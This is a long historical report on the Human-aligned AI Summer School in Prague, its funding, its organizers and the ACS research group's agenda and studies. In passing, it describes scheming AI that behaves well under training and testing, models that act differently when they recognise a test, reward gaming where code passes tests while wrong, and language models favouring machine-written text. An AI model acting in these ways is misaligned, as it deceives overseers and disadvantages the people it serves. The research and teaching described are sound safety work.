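# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague since 2019: the pandemic break and the return under the ACS research group

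## The first two schools, the break after 2019 and the people who restarted it

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a four-day course in Prague on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and value. It ran in 2018 and 2019, then not again until 2022. The organizers have since announced editions for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Alignment is a problem because developers have to express a goal in a form that a machine can act on, and they usually leave something out. A program that learns by collecting a reward may find a way to collect it without doing the job. Organizers of a workshop on the subject at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, compared this to the misaligned incentives common among people. They asked how to build systems that reliably do what a user has in mind, and how to keep those systems in line with the goals of society, which is even harder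 because users want different things.

The school focuses more on methods and ways of framing alignment questions than on the latest results. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026), its organizers invited researchers who want to learn about alignment, PhD students, people who work on machine learning outside universities, and talented students. They assume everyone arrives with a working knowledge of current machine learning.

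### The schools of 2018 and 2019

The first school took place in the summer of 2018. One attendee later summarised what they remembered from about fifteen hours of talks, warning that the summary was incomplete. Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, inferring what people want from what they do. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the reward that would best explain a person's observed behaviour. The answer depends heavily on how rational the person is assumed to be, because someone who plays chess badly and someone who is trying to lose can make the same moves.

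Victoria Krakovna spoke on side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase on its way across a room. One proposal, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been by default. Breaking the vase incurs a large penalty because no later action can bring back the states in which it is whole. Daniel Braun spoke on decisions under limited information and computing power, and Abram Demski on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Most of this concerns idealized agents with explicit rewards or utilities. The attendee's summary does not mention language models, which were a main topic of the school by 2024.

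The summary's title at first called the event a camp, and one of the organizers corrected it. AI Safety Camp, a separate event with many of the same organizers and participants, was due in Prague that October. The organizer explained that the school followed the pattern of an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks, social events, a structured programme and little time for one's own research. At the camp, by contrast, participants spent most of their time on independent research, and there were no talks by senior researchers, no coffee breaks and no university backing. The organizer thought they might try combining the two formats one day.

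The camp's way of working produced written results. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a computer scientist who has since announced several of the schools, worked with three others at the second camp on learning values in games, and the team described the work in a blog post. Another team there wrote a paper and presented it at a conference workshop in 2019. The effects of a four-day lecture course are harder to trace because it has no such output.

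Less is on record about the second school, in 2019, and its date is known only roughly. Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators had just founded Epistea, an organization for research and teaching on rationality, which held a workshop in the countryside near Prague from 28 July to 3 August. Epistea told prospective participants that it had planned the dates so that they could also attend the school, so the school probably took place just before or after the workshop.

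Kulveit, a physicist by training, was at the time a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. In a biography from those years, he listed the school among his other projects, along with Epistea Lab and a European summer programme on rationality.

### No school in 2020 or 2021

The organizers number their schools, so the gap is easy to date. In May 2024 Kulveit posted *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024), an invitation to the fourth. The two between that one and the first were the 2019 school and the one that *prg.ai newsletter #25*, a bulletin about AI in Prague, listed for 4–7 August 2022, so there was no school in 2020, 2021 or 2023.

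Neither Kulveit nor Gavenčiak seems to have said publicly why the school stopped. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The closest parallel to the school's break is what happened to Epistea. At the end of February 2020, Nora Ammann (2020) advertised a workshop near Oxford in *Epistea Workshop Series*. It was set for mid-May, with applications due on 15 March, and was the first of three planned in Europe. Epistea later wrote in *Announcing a new organization*, which was online by May 2023, that the pandemic had paused its workshop plans and that most of its original staff had moved on to other projects. Kulveit was involved in both Epistea and the school, and both brought people together in one place for several days, so whatever stopped the workshops would very likely have stopped the school too. The staff departures may matter as much as the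 closures, because an event that depends on a handful of people does not automatically restart when people can travel again.

Other Prague events also paused and returned. The newsletter that listed the 2022 school also announced the return of a summer school on multi-robot systems after a year off and an amateur robotics competition after two, citing COVID-19 for both breaks. The entry for the alignment school, directly after the one for the robotics school, gave no such explanation.

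There is better evidence about what the organizers were doing instead. In a series of posts from March 2022, written as Jan K, Kulveit described leaving AI alignment work for a full year to work on the pandemic. He had expected academic epidemic modellers to fail governments by keeping raw results to themselves, serving prestigious clients in the United States and Britain, and producing plain forecasts when decision-makers needed scenarios that estimated what would follow from each available policy. After trying for about two weeks to persuade somebody better placed to act, he started Epidemic Forecasting. He recruited colleagues from FHI and friends from the Czech association for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

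The team built a public dashboard of estimated infections for most countries, advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium of the Africa CDC. It also compiled a database of the measures governments had tried and estimated how well each one worked. *Science* accepted the resulting paper about half a year after the work began. In Czechia, Kulveit helped design the contact-tracing system and worked on a scheme that adjusted restrictions automatically according to risk. He then helped create and run the scientific advisory group that guided the Czech government from March to June 2021. He estimated that he spent "high tens, maybe low hundreds of hours" in meetings with members of the government.

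Kulveit's list of contributors to these projects includes Gavenčiak and Irena Kotíková, who later took charge of Epistea. The list covers all the projects together, so it does not show what each person did on the *Science* paper. A second paper names Gavenčiak, Joshua Monrad and Kulveit as equal contributors. Gavenčiak, Monrad and colleagues (2021) posted it in June 2021 as a preprint on medRxiv, a server for health research. Gavenčiak gave Epidemic Forecasting as his only affiliation, and Kulveit gave it alongside FHI. A revised version followed on 8 August 2021, in the part of the summer when the school usually runs.

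In a footnote to *Hinges and crises* (2022), an essay he wrote with Gavin Leech, Kulveit said that his work on the pandemic had taken time away from AI alignment and strategy work at FHI. He did not mention the school there or in the longer account of the projects.

Restrictions on travel and gatherings would have been enough to rule out an international course in 2020, regardless of the organizers' other work. The reason there was no school in summer 2021 is less clear. Kulveit's advisory work for the Czech government ran until June of that year, and the organizers had announced both the 2024 and 2026 schools by about 20 May. On a similar schedule, he would have had to prepare a 2021 school while still helping to run the advisory group. A shortage of organizers' time is therefore a plausible second cause, though this is an inference from dates.

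### A university group with a nonprofit beside it

Kulveit and Gavenčiak founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) before the school returned. They announced it in 2022 and expected to open formal hiring in mid-June, several weeks before the third school. They formed the group's core, and the mathematician Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were its first collaborators. The group studies alignment in settings where many people, institutions and AI systems interact.

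The academic side of ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study (CTS), a small interdisciplinary institute of Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences. A nonprofit supports the group in parallel. The founders said the nonprofit gave them more flexibility, access to resources and the ability to pay people competitively. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) later illustrated the point about pay, offering contracts of one or two years at $80,000 to $300,000 in October 2025, in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

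Their reasons for staying inside a university were more unusual, since much alignment research had grown up outside academia. They thought colleagues in the field underrated how much knowledge universities hold, and they wanted easy access to it. They called parts of academic culture and its incentives dysfunctional but considered other parts very good, and hoped academic critics would hold the group to those better norms. Careers were another consideration, because a young researcher who spends two years on independent alignment work may have little to show a hiring committee. ACS could supervise master's and doctoral dissertations, so students could earn degrees for alignment work.

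CTS is an odd home for a group that works on AI, and the founders chose it partly for that reason. CTS's *People* page lists philosophers who edit the works of the Czech phenomenologist Jan Patočka, ecologists, an archaeologist of the Neolithic, a mathematical physicist who studies phase transitions, and economists who work on game theory. Kulveit appears there as a theorist of complex systems and AI alignment, and Gavenčiak as a theoretical computer scientist concerned with existential risks and the long-term safety of AI. The organizers sought a similar mixture for the 2022 school, when they encouraged applications from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. CTS has people in or near all three fields. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated event listing whose wording matches the 2022 invitation, also gives CTS as the venue.

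Both founders have kept the connection. On his current LessWrong profile, Kulveit describes himself as a researcher at ACS, within CTS and Charles University. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, calls him the group's principal investigator, and its *Jan Kulveit* page credits him as a co-founder of ACS and Epidemic Forecasting.

### Epistea's second life, and who organizes the school

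Epistea changed its purpose in the same year. Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an organization that receives and administers grants for projects with no legal entity of their own. She and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as an umbrella for projects on clear thinking and on existential risk, with Kotíková in charge. Epistea had paused its own workshops in 2020, and after the change it mostly helped other people run theirs.

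Epistea provides routine support that a small event with foreign guests would struggle to do without. It manages payments and accounts, books travel and accommodation, handles reimbursements, applications and visas, and organizes conferences and retreats. It is especially suited to projects in the European Union because it is based in a member state. When Epistea announced the new arrangement, Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. The team had no institutional funding of its own and relied on project grants and on overhead fees from the projects it served.

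Epistea listed the projects it ran separately from those it supported. It ran Fixed Point, a coworking and community space in Prague, and the Prague Fall Season, a programme of events and residencies. It supported ACS, the summer school and the PIBBSS programme (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), but did not specify which services each received. ACS and the school have separate entries, which suggests that the school was not simply one of the group's activities. ACS did not name its supporting nonprofit when it announced itself in 2022, but Epistea fits the description, at least by 2023.

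So who organizes the school? For most years the public evidence consists of names on announcements, and a byline proves only who posted something.

Kulveit has claimed the first two schools as a project of his. The organizer also remarked that AI Safety Camp, unlike the school, lacked university backing, which implies that a university backed the school in 2018, four years before ACS existed. In 2022 the prg.ai newsletter carried a call for student volunteers to prepare venues and help with logistics, but it named nobody in charge. Kulveit announced the 2024 school. That announcement also appears on Gavenčiak's LessWrong page, along with those for 2025 and 2026. In the summer of 2025 Gavenčiak wrote there that "we have accepted a very strong cohort so far", which suggests he was involved in admissions.

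The 2026 announcement has the longest byline: Anna Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovarik and Kulveit. Gajdova's earlier posts have little to do with ACS. They include co-signed notices for Epistea's workshops in early 2020, before the pandemic stopped them, and since then have mostly advertised rationality camps for teenagers. The school thus draws on people around Epistea as well as on the research group.

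*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) and the 2024 and 2026 announcements do not name an organizing institution. Kulveit and Gavenčiak lead ACS and have announced the recent schools, so the group almost certainly influences the programme. It is unclear whether ACS has ever been the formal organizer, but it cannot have been in 2018 or 2019.

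## The schools of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026

The school returned in 2022 in the same form as before the break, with four days of lectures, smaller workshops, panels and time for informal conversation in Prague. Its subjects have changed a good deal since then. The organizers' invitations show fairly well what they planned each time, but there is much less evidence about who came and what they heard.

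### August 2022: an invitation to other disciplines

The third school was due to run from 4 to 7 August 2022, with 150 participants. *Open Thread 226* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers interested in AI risk, advertised a three-day programme with applications due before 19 June. "Three-day" is probably a mistake, because *prg.ai newsletter #25* gives four dates and the organizers had obtained a grant for a four-day event.

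Applicants needed to know deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The event listing on the Privacy Salon website also recommended a basic grasp of alignment, including ideas such as specification gaming, instrumental goals and interpretability. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a goal but not its intent. Instrumental goals, such as getting money or computing power, help with almost any other goal, so very different systems might all pursue them. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

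These requirements also applied to the evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and statistical physicists whom the school especially encouraged to apply, so they had to know modern machine learning before they came. The notices did not explain why these fields were chosen, but each is fairly clearly relevant to alignment. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things, and alignment researchers often cite this as a warning about training AI. Behavioural economists study systematic mistakes in human choices, which complicate the value learning that Filan had taught in 2018. Statistical mechanics explains how the behaviour of a large system arises from many small interactions. It is unknown how many researchers from these fields applied or attended.

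None of the three notices named a speaker. The Privacy Salon listing gives the venue, CTS, an address in Břehová street in central Prague. The listing appears in the website's calendar between events on 31 July and 5 August, which fits a start on 4 August. The organizers mentioned "venues" in their call for student volunteers, so they may have used more than one building.

### The missing year

The organizers do not seem to have explained why there was no school in 2023. A shortage of money is one possible reason. The school's main known funder is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement. The LTFF had less to give that year. In the report *April 2023*, which covers the fund's grants since January 2022, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022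 as funding across the field shrank. By their estimate, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. They had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the proposals that still met it. On 3 July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve, or roughly a month's spending.

The fund's standard was highest around September 2023 and fell as donations arrived. The school returned the following summer, which is consistent with a funding shortage. But in March 2023 the same fund gave $100,000 to the PIBBSS fellowship, another programme that Epistea supported, so related projects could still get money. The grants that Bergal and colleagues published up to that month include none for a 2023 school. This is weak evidence, because 52 grantees asked the fund to leave them out of its public report, and the organizers may never have applied.

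The organisers may have been short of time in 2023, when Kulveit and Gavenčiak were building up a research group they had announced only the year before. Or they may have meant to hold the school every second year, as the dates of the third and fourth suggest, and changed their minds before 2025.

### July 2024: language models at the centre

The fourth school, planned for 17 to 20 July 2024, had six main topics. It opened with an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it, then covered the methods developers use to align large language models.

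The organizers named two of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. DPO uses the same comparisons to adjust the language model directly, making the preferred answers more likely without the second model. The organizers also promised to cover the shortcomings of such methods. A well-known weakness of both is that people sometimes prefer an answer that flatters or persuades them to a correct one, and the model learns from those preferences.

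The next two topics, evaluation and interpretability, were different ways of finding out what a model has learned. In evaluation, researchers give a model questions or tasks and record what it does, while in interpretability they study what happens inside it. The two complement each other because a model may behave well in every test researchers think of and still contain something that would make it behave badly elsewhere.

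The fifth of the six topics in 2024 was alignment theory. The organizers contrasted it with "prosaic" approaches, which deal with current systems, and said theory aims at a deeper understanding that will carry over to other systems. Most of the 2018 school, as far as its contents are known, would have fit this topic.

The last topic was alignment in settings with many people and many AI systems. The organizers asked what an AI should be aligned to when the people affected by it want different things. They argued that any solution to the alignment problem has to work in such settings, because most realistic situations already involve several parties and a method that works only for a single user leaves out much of the problem. Others in the field could reply that nobody knows how to make one system reliably do what one person intends, and that this has to come first.

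The organizers published a partial list of speakers with the invitation and promised more names later.

### July 2025: strategy, and places still open in June

The organizers grouped the programme of the fifth school, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, into three areas. The first, technical research, again included evaluations and interpretability, along with two subjects that the 2024 outline had not named. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly. Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, to study how the fault arises and test ways of removing it.

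The second area, AI strategy, differed most from 2024. Participants would discuss when powerful AI might arrive, how governments might deal with it, and economic models of its development. They would also consider gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future without any single AI seizing it. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of these, governments and companies could gradually pay less attention to people, even if each system did what its owner asked. The organizers hoped that these questions would inform technical research.

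The third area continued the school's older theoretical interests. It covered theories of agency, cooperation among many agents, and bounded rationality (decision-making under limits), which Braun had lectured on in 2018.

This is the only one of the four schools whose invitation has a full list of confirmed speakers, ten in all. Kulveit and Vojta Kovarik were based in Prague, Kovarik at the Czech Technical University. Fazl Barez and Lewis Hammond were at Oxford, and Hammond also worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Torben Swoboda had posts at KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School in Belgium, Gavin Leech was at Cambridge and the firm Arb Research, and Nathaniel Sauerberg was at the University of Texas at Austin. Two speakers worked for large AI developers, Noah Siegel at Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger, who was to speak remotely, at Anthropic. Standa Fort had worked for both companies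 and was at a startup that the organizers did not name.

Seven of the ten speakers had a university affiliation. Three came from the organizers' circle, namely Kulveit, Kovarik and Leech, who had been one of the first ACS collaborators.

In late June, about four weeks before the start, the organizers announced that they still had places and some extra money to support participants. They asked readers to help spread the word, and said they particularly wanted students and researchers who were new to alignment but strong in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. Without the number of applications, it is impossible to tell whether demand was low, because the organizers were choosing among applicants as applications came in and could have turned people away while places remained.

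### July 2026: the old arguments under review

According to Gajdova's LessWrong page, she and three co-organizers announced on 20 May 2026 that the sixth school would run from 13 to 16 July. They expected to fill most places by mid-June and were still confirming the speakers. The final speaker list does not seem to have circulated as widely as the announcement.

The first of its five topics was a review of the classical arguments for AI risk. The organizers wanted to examine how each had held up against a decade of evidence, and how well existing solutions might work on more capable systems. They gave three examples. Risks from discontinuities come from sudden jumps in ability that leave people no time to adjust. Mesa-optimization is the possibility that training produces a system whose goal differs from the one it was trained on. A scheming AI would behave well during training and testing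 so that it could pursue such a goal later. Researchers worked out most of these arguments before there were capable language models to test them on, so a school in 2018 could only have taught them as theory.

The second topic was post-training, the work that turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. In 2024 the organizers had named RLHF and DPO. Two years later they listed three other items:

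- Character training shapes a model's personality and values.
- Mid-training continues the general training on more carefully chosen material, before the final stages.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, for instance when a calculation comes out right or a piece of code passes its tests.

RLVR avoids the problem of people preferring a pleasing answer to a correct one, but it still has the older problem of a program earning its reward without doing the job, because code can pass a set of tests and still be wrong.

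A third topic, on understanding AI systems, ranged from interpretability to "LLM psychology", which studies a language model's behaviour much as a psychologist studies a person's. The fourth was whether different capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a structure that leads very different learners to the same basic concepts. The related Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable. The question matters for alignment because a goal is easier to convey to a machine that has roughly the same concepts as people, while a machine with quite different concepts may misinterpret an instruction that seems clear to a person.

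The fifth topic was again systems of many people, institutions and AIs. The organizers asked how to align a whole civilization after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### Evidence that the schools took place

The organizers' later invitations are the best evidence that the 2022, 2024 and 2025 schools took place, and they leave little doubt. In 2024 and 2025 the organizers referred applicants to the programme of the previous school, and in 2026 they pointed to an archive of recordings from earlier years. They also counted all three schools when numbering later ones. The only evidence for the sixth school, in 2026, is its announcement.

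The only attendance figures are the numbers planned in advance, and no participant seems to have published an account of any school since 2022. The attendee's summary of the 2018 school remains the only detailed report from an audience member. Recordings can preserve the lectures, but they are a poor guide to the workshops and conversations that took up much of the rest of the programme.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

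The 2022 grant is the best documented. Bergal and colleagues list $110,000, approved in March 2022, for a four-day school with 150 participants. Websites that compile grant data name the Czech Association for Effective Altruism as the recipient, but the fund's report names Gavenčiak as the applicant. Both may be right if he applied and the association received the money.

The same kind of secondary listing shows two later grants to Epistea, $160,000 for 130 participants in 2024 and $115,000 for 120 in 2025. The 2024 entry gives the location as "Prague/Vienna", although the organizers invited people only to Prague. This is probably because ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened in Vienna on 21 July 2024, the day after the school ended. The organizers may have planned something around the conference or considered moving the school closer to it.

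A grant to Epistea shows that it received the money, but not necessarily that it ran the project. In March 2024 the LTFF also awarded Epistea $103,822 for a year of PIBBSS and described it as the fiscal sponsor.

The grants come to about $733 per planned place for 2022, $1,231 for 2024 and $958 for 2025. These figures don't show the full cost of a place, because the school may have had other income, and a borrowed lecture hall or volunteer help would lower its expenses without appearing in any grant. They are also based on planned places rather than attendance, so if only 100 people had come in 2022, the fund would have paid $1,100 per person. The 68% rise between 2022 and 2024 could reflect higher prices, more travel support, the Vienna plan or the loss of other funding.

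The figures are more useful for a rough comparison with the fund's other grants. In February 2023 the fund gave $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, for which the organizers planned to invite around 40 people. That is about $1,820 per invited person, or $910 per person per day, compared with $183 for the Prague school in 2022. Part of the difference must be the cost of flying researchers from Britain and the United States to Japan. Even so, the school was a cheap way to reach many people for a short time.

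The fund explained some of its grants at length but gave the school only a single line in a table, so its reasons for supporting the school are unknown. Bergal wrote about a retreat for the winners of an alignment contest that retreats had a good record of drawing people further into the field, especially when they could meet professionals there. The same reasoning would apply to the school, though contest winners are a more select group.

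Other funders are hard to identify. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so it probably paid for part of that year's school indirectly. The invitations do not mention a fee. The offer of financial support in 2025 implies that participants had some costs, but these could have been only travel and accommodation.

No funding figure has been published for the 2026 school. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers grants from 2017 to 2025. If the fund made its decision in the spring before the school opened, as it did for the 2022 school, any grant would be too recent to appear there.

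### The four schools compared

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4–7 August | 17–20 July | 22–25 July | 13–16 July |
| Main subjects | Alignment, with a call to other disciplines | Language models, evaluation, interpretability, theory, many-agent settings | Technical research, strategy, foundations | Risk arguments, post-training, understanding AIs, representations, complex systems |
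| Speakers named in advance | None in the notices | Partial list | Ten | Not yet confirmed in May |
| Planned places | 150 | 130 | 120 | Unknown |
| LTFF grant | $110,000 | $160,000 | $115,000 | Unknown |
| Applicant or recipient | Gavenčiak (applicant) | Epistea | Epistea | Unknown |
| Grant per planned place | $733 | $1,231 | $958 | Unknown |

The organizers kept the same length, technical level and mixture of lectures, workshops and panels, and in every invitation they emphasized teaching approaches over presenting new results. The programme changed as those approaches did, for example with the move from RLHF to RLVR. The planned size fell by a fifth between 2022 and 2025, and Epistea took over as the grant recipient. In 2022 the organizers specifically invited biologists, economists and physicists, but they did not repeat this in later announcements. When they had places to fill in 2025,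 they sought people from machine learning, mathematics and computer science.

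## What ACS researches and what the school does for it

Much alignment research starts from the simple case of one person and one AI, but ACS's work does not. In the podcast episode *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit said this was partly because he doubted that the first very capable AI would be strong enough to decide everything for everyone else.

### The founding agenda

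Kulveit and Gavenčiak set out the research programme in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), which they wrote with Leech. They began with boundaries between systems that have different goals, such as a developer and its AI, or an AI company and a government. The founders expected problems at different boundaries to affect one another strongly, whereas researchers usually work on one boundary and assume the others can wait. One of their examples was a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. If its developers succeeded completely in making it follow their instructions, it would become more useful to anyone who wanted to sway an election.

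Their second idea, hierarchical agency, concerns agents made up of other agents. A company pursues goals, and so do the people who work for it. Game theory offers plenty of mathematics for two rival companies, but the founders knew of no equally good account of a company and its own staff. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a collective one, but it does not easily express the opposite direction, such as what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. Models of markets and traders cover both directions but allow too few kinds of interaction. Kulveit told Filan that letting traders make even a few deals outside the market changes how the whole system behaves.

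One reader of the founding post pointed out that organizational economists already use a lot of game theory to study firms and their employees, but also called that field unsolved. The gap may therefore be smaller than the founders suggested but still open.

The third idea is that a person may not want one consistent set of things. In the founders' toy model, a person H has several parts with different wants, and a rule Σ combines them into a decision. An alignment method f then produces an AI, A = f(H). The result depends on Σ. Suppose ambition and the need for money each score working late at +1, while attachment to family scores it at −5. If the parts vote, the person works late by two to one. If their scores are added, the total is −3 and the person goes home. An AI could be aligned with either answer. Its task might also be easier if the conflict disappeared, which would give it a reason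 to push the person to become more consistent. The founders considered that pressure potentially dangerous and thought too few people were studying it.

The last idea is an ecosystem of AI services, none able to take over the rest, in place of a single powerful AI. In the interview, Kulveit gave the example of buying a car through an AI assistant from a dealer who also has one. If the dealer's assistant insists that the offer is amazing and the buyer must accept, the buyer's assistant should not simply obey. Developers train assistants to be helpful and compliant, which suits a single user but becomes a weakness in a negotiation. The founders also worried that many interacting systems could produce patterns that behave as if they had goals of their own.

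### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI safety for decades, rejected this approach in the comments on the founding post. He considered the boundary between developers and a single AI far harder and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. An employee selling an AI company's code to China is a terrible security problem, he argued, but stopping that employee takes none of the skills needed to build a powerful AI that does not destroy the world. He thought the same of persuading governments. In his view, nobody had a reasonable plan for the technical problem, so people were turning to easier problems and drawing neat diagrams to connect them to it. He did not object to governance work as long as the people doing it admitted that it could not succeed without a technical solution.

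Someone on the ACS side replied that the disagreement came down to how AI will develop. Yudkowsky pictured a sharp line between weak systems that cannot help with alignment and strong ones that kill everyone by default. The respondent argued that if progress is mostly continuous, people have a chance to notice trouble and slow down, and politics will have changed a great deal before the decisive period. No single AI would be stronger than the rest of the world combined, so its owners could not settle politics by defeating everyone else. The respondent conceded that, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, they would be much more pessimistic about their own work. In another comment, a defender of the approach argued that nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is, and that looking at only one boundary hides this.

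Two other commenters were unconvinced that continuity was the source of the disagreement. One complained that the reply had bundled separate claims together. AI might develop slowly, for example, and there might still be no model that is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to help with alignment. The other had reacted to the post much as Yudkowsky did.

They seem partly right. Gradual progress would make the other boundaries matter more, but it would not show that work on them helps with the technical problem. The best answer to Yudkowsky would be a theory useful at several boundaries, including the one between developers and their AI. Hierarchical agency was supposed to supply such a theory. Two years later Kulveit described it to Filan as "a bit of a moonshot" and said the group did not yet have the mathematics.

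### From theory to experiments

By then ACS was dividing most of its time between two more manageable projects. One was a theory of how agents with limited reasoning interact. It drew on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of those predictions come true. In a paper of December 2023, Kulveit and his co-authors compared language models with such a brain and found that the main difference was in feedback. A person who moves a hand sees the result at once, whereas the effects of a model's output on the world reach later training data only slowly, if at all.

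The other project consisted of experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences. The experiments need only ordinary paid access to a model, so a small university group can do them. ACS wrote software called InterLab to run them in large numbers.

#### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues published a paper on gradual disempowerment. The co-authors came from ACS, the University of Toronto, the British research funder ARIA and other organizations. They started from the idea that institutions may neglect people they no longer need. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. The effects also spread from one area to another. AI companies can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, then use that influence to become wealthier.

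This combines two of the founding ideas. In the 2024 interview, Kulveit had already described a corporation that moves more and more of its thinking from employees to AI and remains an agent, while the individuals inside it lose their bargaining power. He compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their rulers depend less on the population. When Filan brought up Norway and Australia as exceptions, Kulveit replied that they probably had decent institutions before the resource wealth, and that a few countries are weak evidence about a general tendency.

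His reply may offer established democracies only limited reassurance. Norway's oil replaced some of the state's income, but Norwegians still ran its ministries, courts and companies, and AI could replace that work too.

Researchers have begun to connect the argument to evidence from everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with language models for cases in which relying on AI could distort people's picture of reality or leave them with value judgments that are not really their own. It did not count following an AI's advice as disempowerment in itself. The study suggested that these distortions could lead to the larger scenario of Kulveit and colleagues if teams of people and AIs that have them work more efficiently than people alone. Such teams could take over important work and steer it away from human values. The study also called that scenario more permanent,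 structural and pervasive than anything in single conversations, so its findings support the argument only indirectly.

#### Do language models prefer their own kind of writing?

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested a more specific way people might lose out. Three of the six authors, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm and Kulveit, were at ACS. The team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. For products, the models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human text; for papers, everything except the abstract; and for films, only the title and year.

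The researchers then showed a model both descriptions of the same item and asked which product, paper or film it would recommend. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first. Human assistants chose between the same descriptions without knowing who had written them.

| Share choosing the machine-written description | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text | People, GPT-3.5 text |
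|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people is essential because models might prefer machine-written text simply because it is better. Laurito and colleagues treated people's preference for that text as a rough upper limit on how much better it was, and counted only the models' additional preference as bias. The gap between models and people is very large for products but disappears for films described by GPT-3.5.

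Reversing the order does not completely remove the effect of a model's tendency to choose the first item, and this can make a preference look much weaker than it is. If a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the machine-written text 90% of the time, it picks the machine-written text at an overall rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

The human test is the study's weak point. It had only 13 participants, six for each kind of item, and the researchers called it preliminary. The film experiment has another problem, since a model writing from memory may include different parts of the plot. It is also unclear whether the models favour machine prose as such or penalize signs of a writer's class or nationality that machine prose lacks. The models are now old, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to current ones. The design is still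 useful, and anyone could repeat the study with newer models and more people.

If the bias persists, people would have to pay for a good model to get their applications or offers past the AI that companies use to sort them. Laurito and colleagues called this cost a "gate tax".

#### Models that notice interference

Members of the group also studied what happens inside a single model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family could detect interference with its internal states. They added the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as love or bread, while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anybody had injected a concept. The earlier text was fixed, so the model could not work out the answer from anything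 strange in its own replies.

The model almost always answered no when asked directly. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers first gave it a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, those probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Readings from inside the network showed a much stronger signal. The probability of "yes" approached 100% in some of the later layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. A test based only on the model's answers could therefore miss the ability.

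The model could also often tell which of nine concepts the researchers had used, a result that random noise would not produce. A perfect score would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information, and the best set of prompts reached 1.66 bits. The model recognized "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

It is less certain why the document helped. The highest accuracy for this model, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In a larger Llama model from Meta, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also changed the answers to unrelated questions that confused the model, by up to 25.8 percentage points. There is good evidence that the model retains information about the interference, but less evidence that explaining the mechanism helps models in general report it.

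The result is useful for safety testing. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and researchers have proposed altering the models' internal activity to prevent this. This method may be less reliable if the models can detect the alteration.

### Who pays for the research

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants that donors then pay. For ACS, the donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The SFF lists general support for ACS of $425,000 in 2022, $58,000 in 2023, $64,000 in 2024 and $400,000 in 2025, plus $306,000 in matching funds in 2025. The grants total $947,000 over the four years, excluding the matching funds. The founders described the group as fully funded in 2022, but the 2023 and 2024 grants would hardly have paid for a group of five, so ACS must have had savings or other donors.

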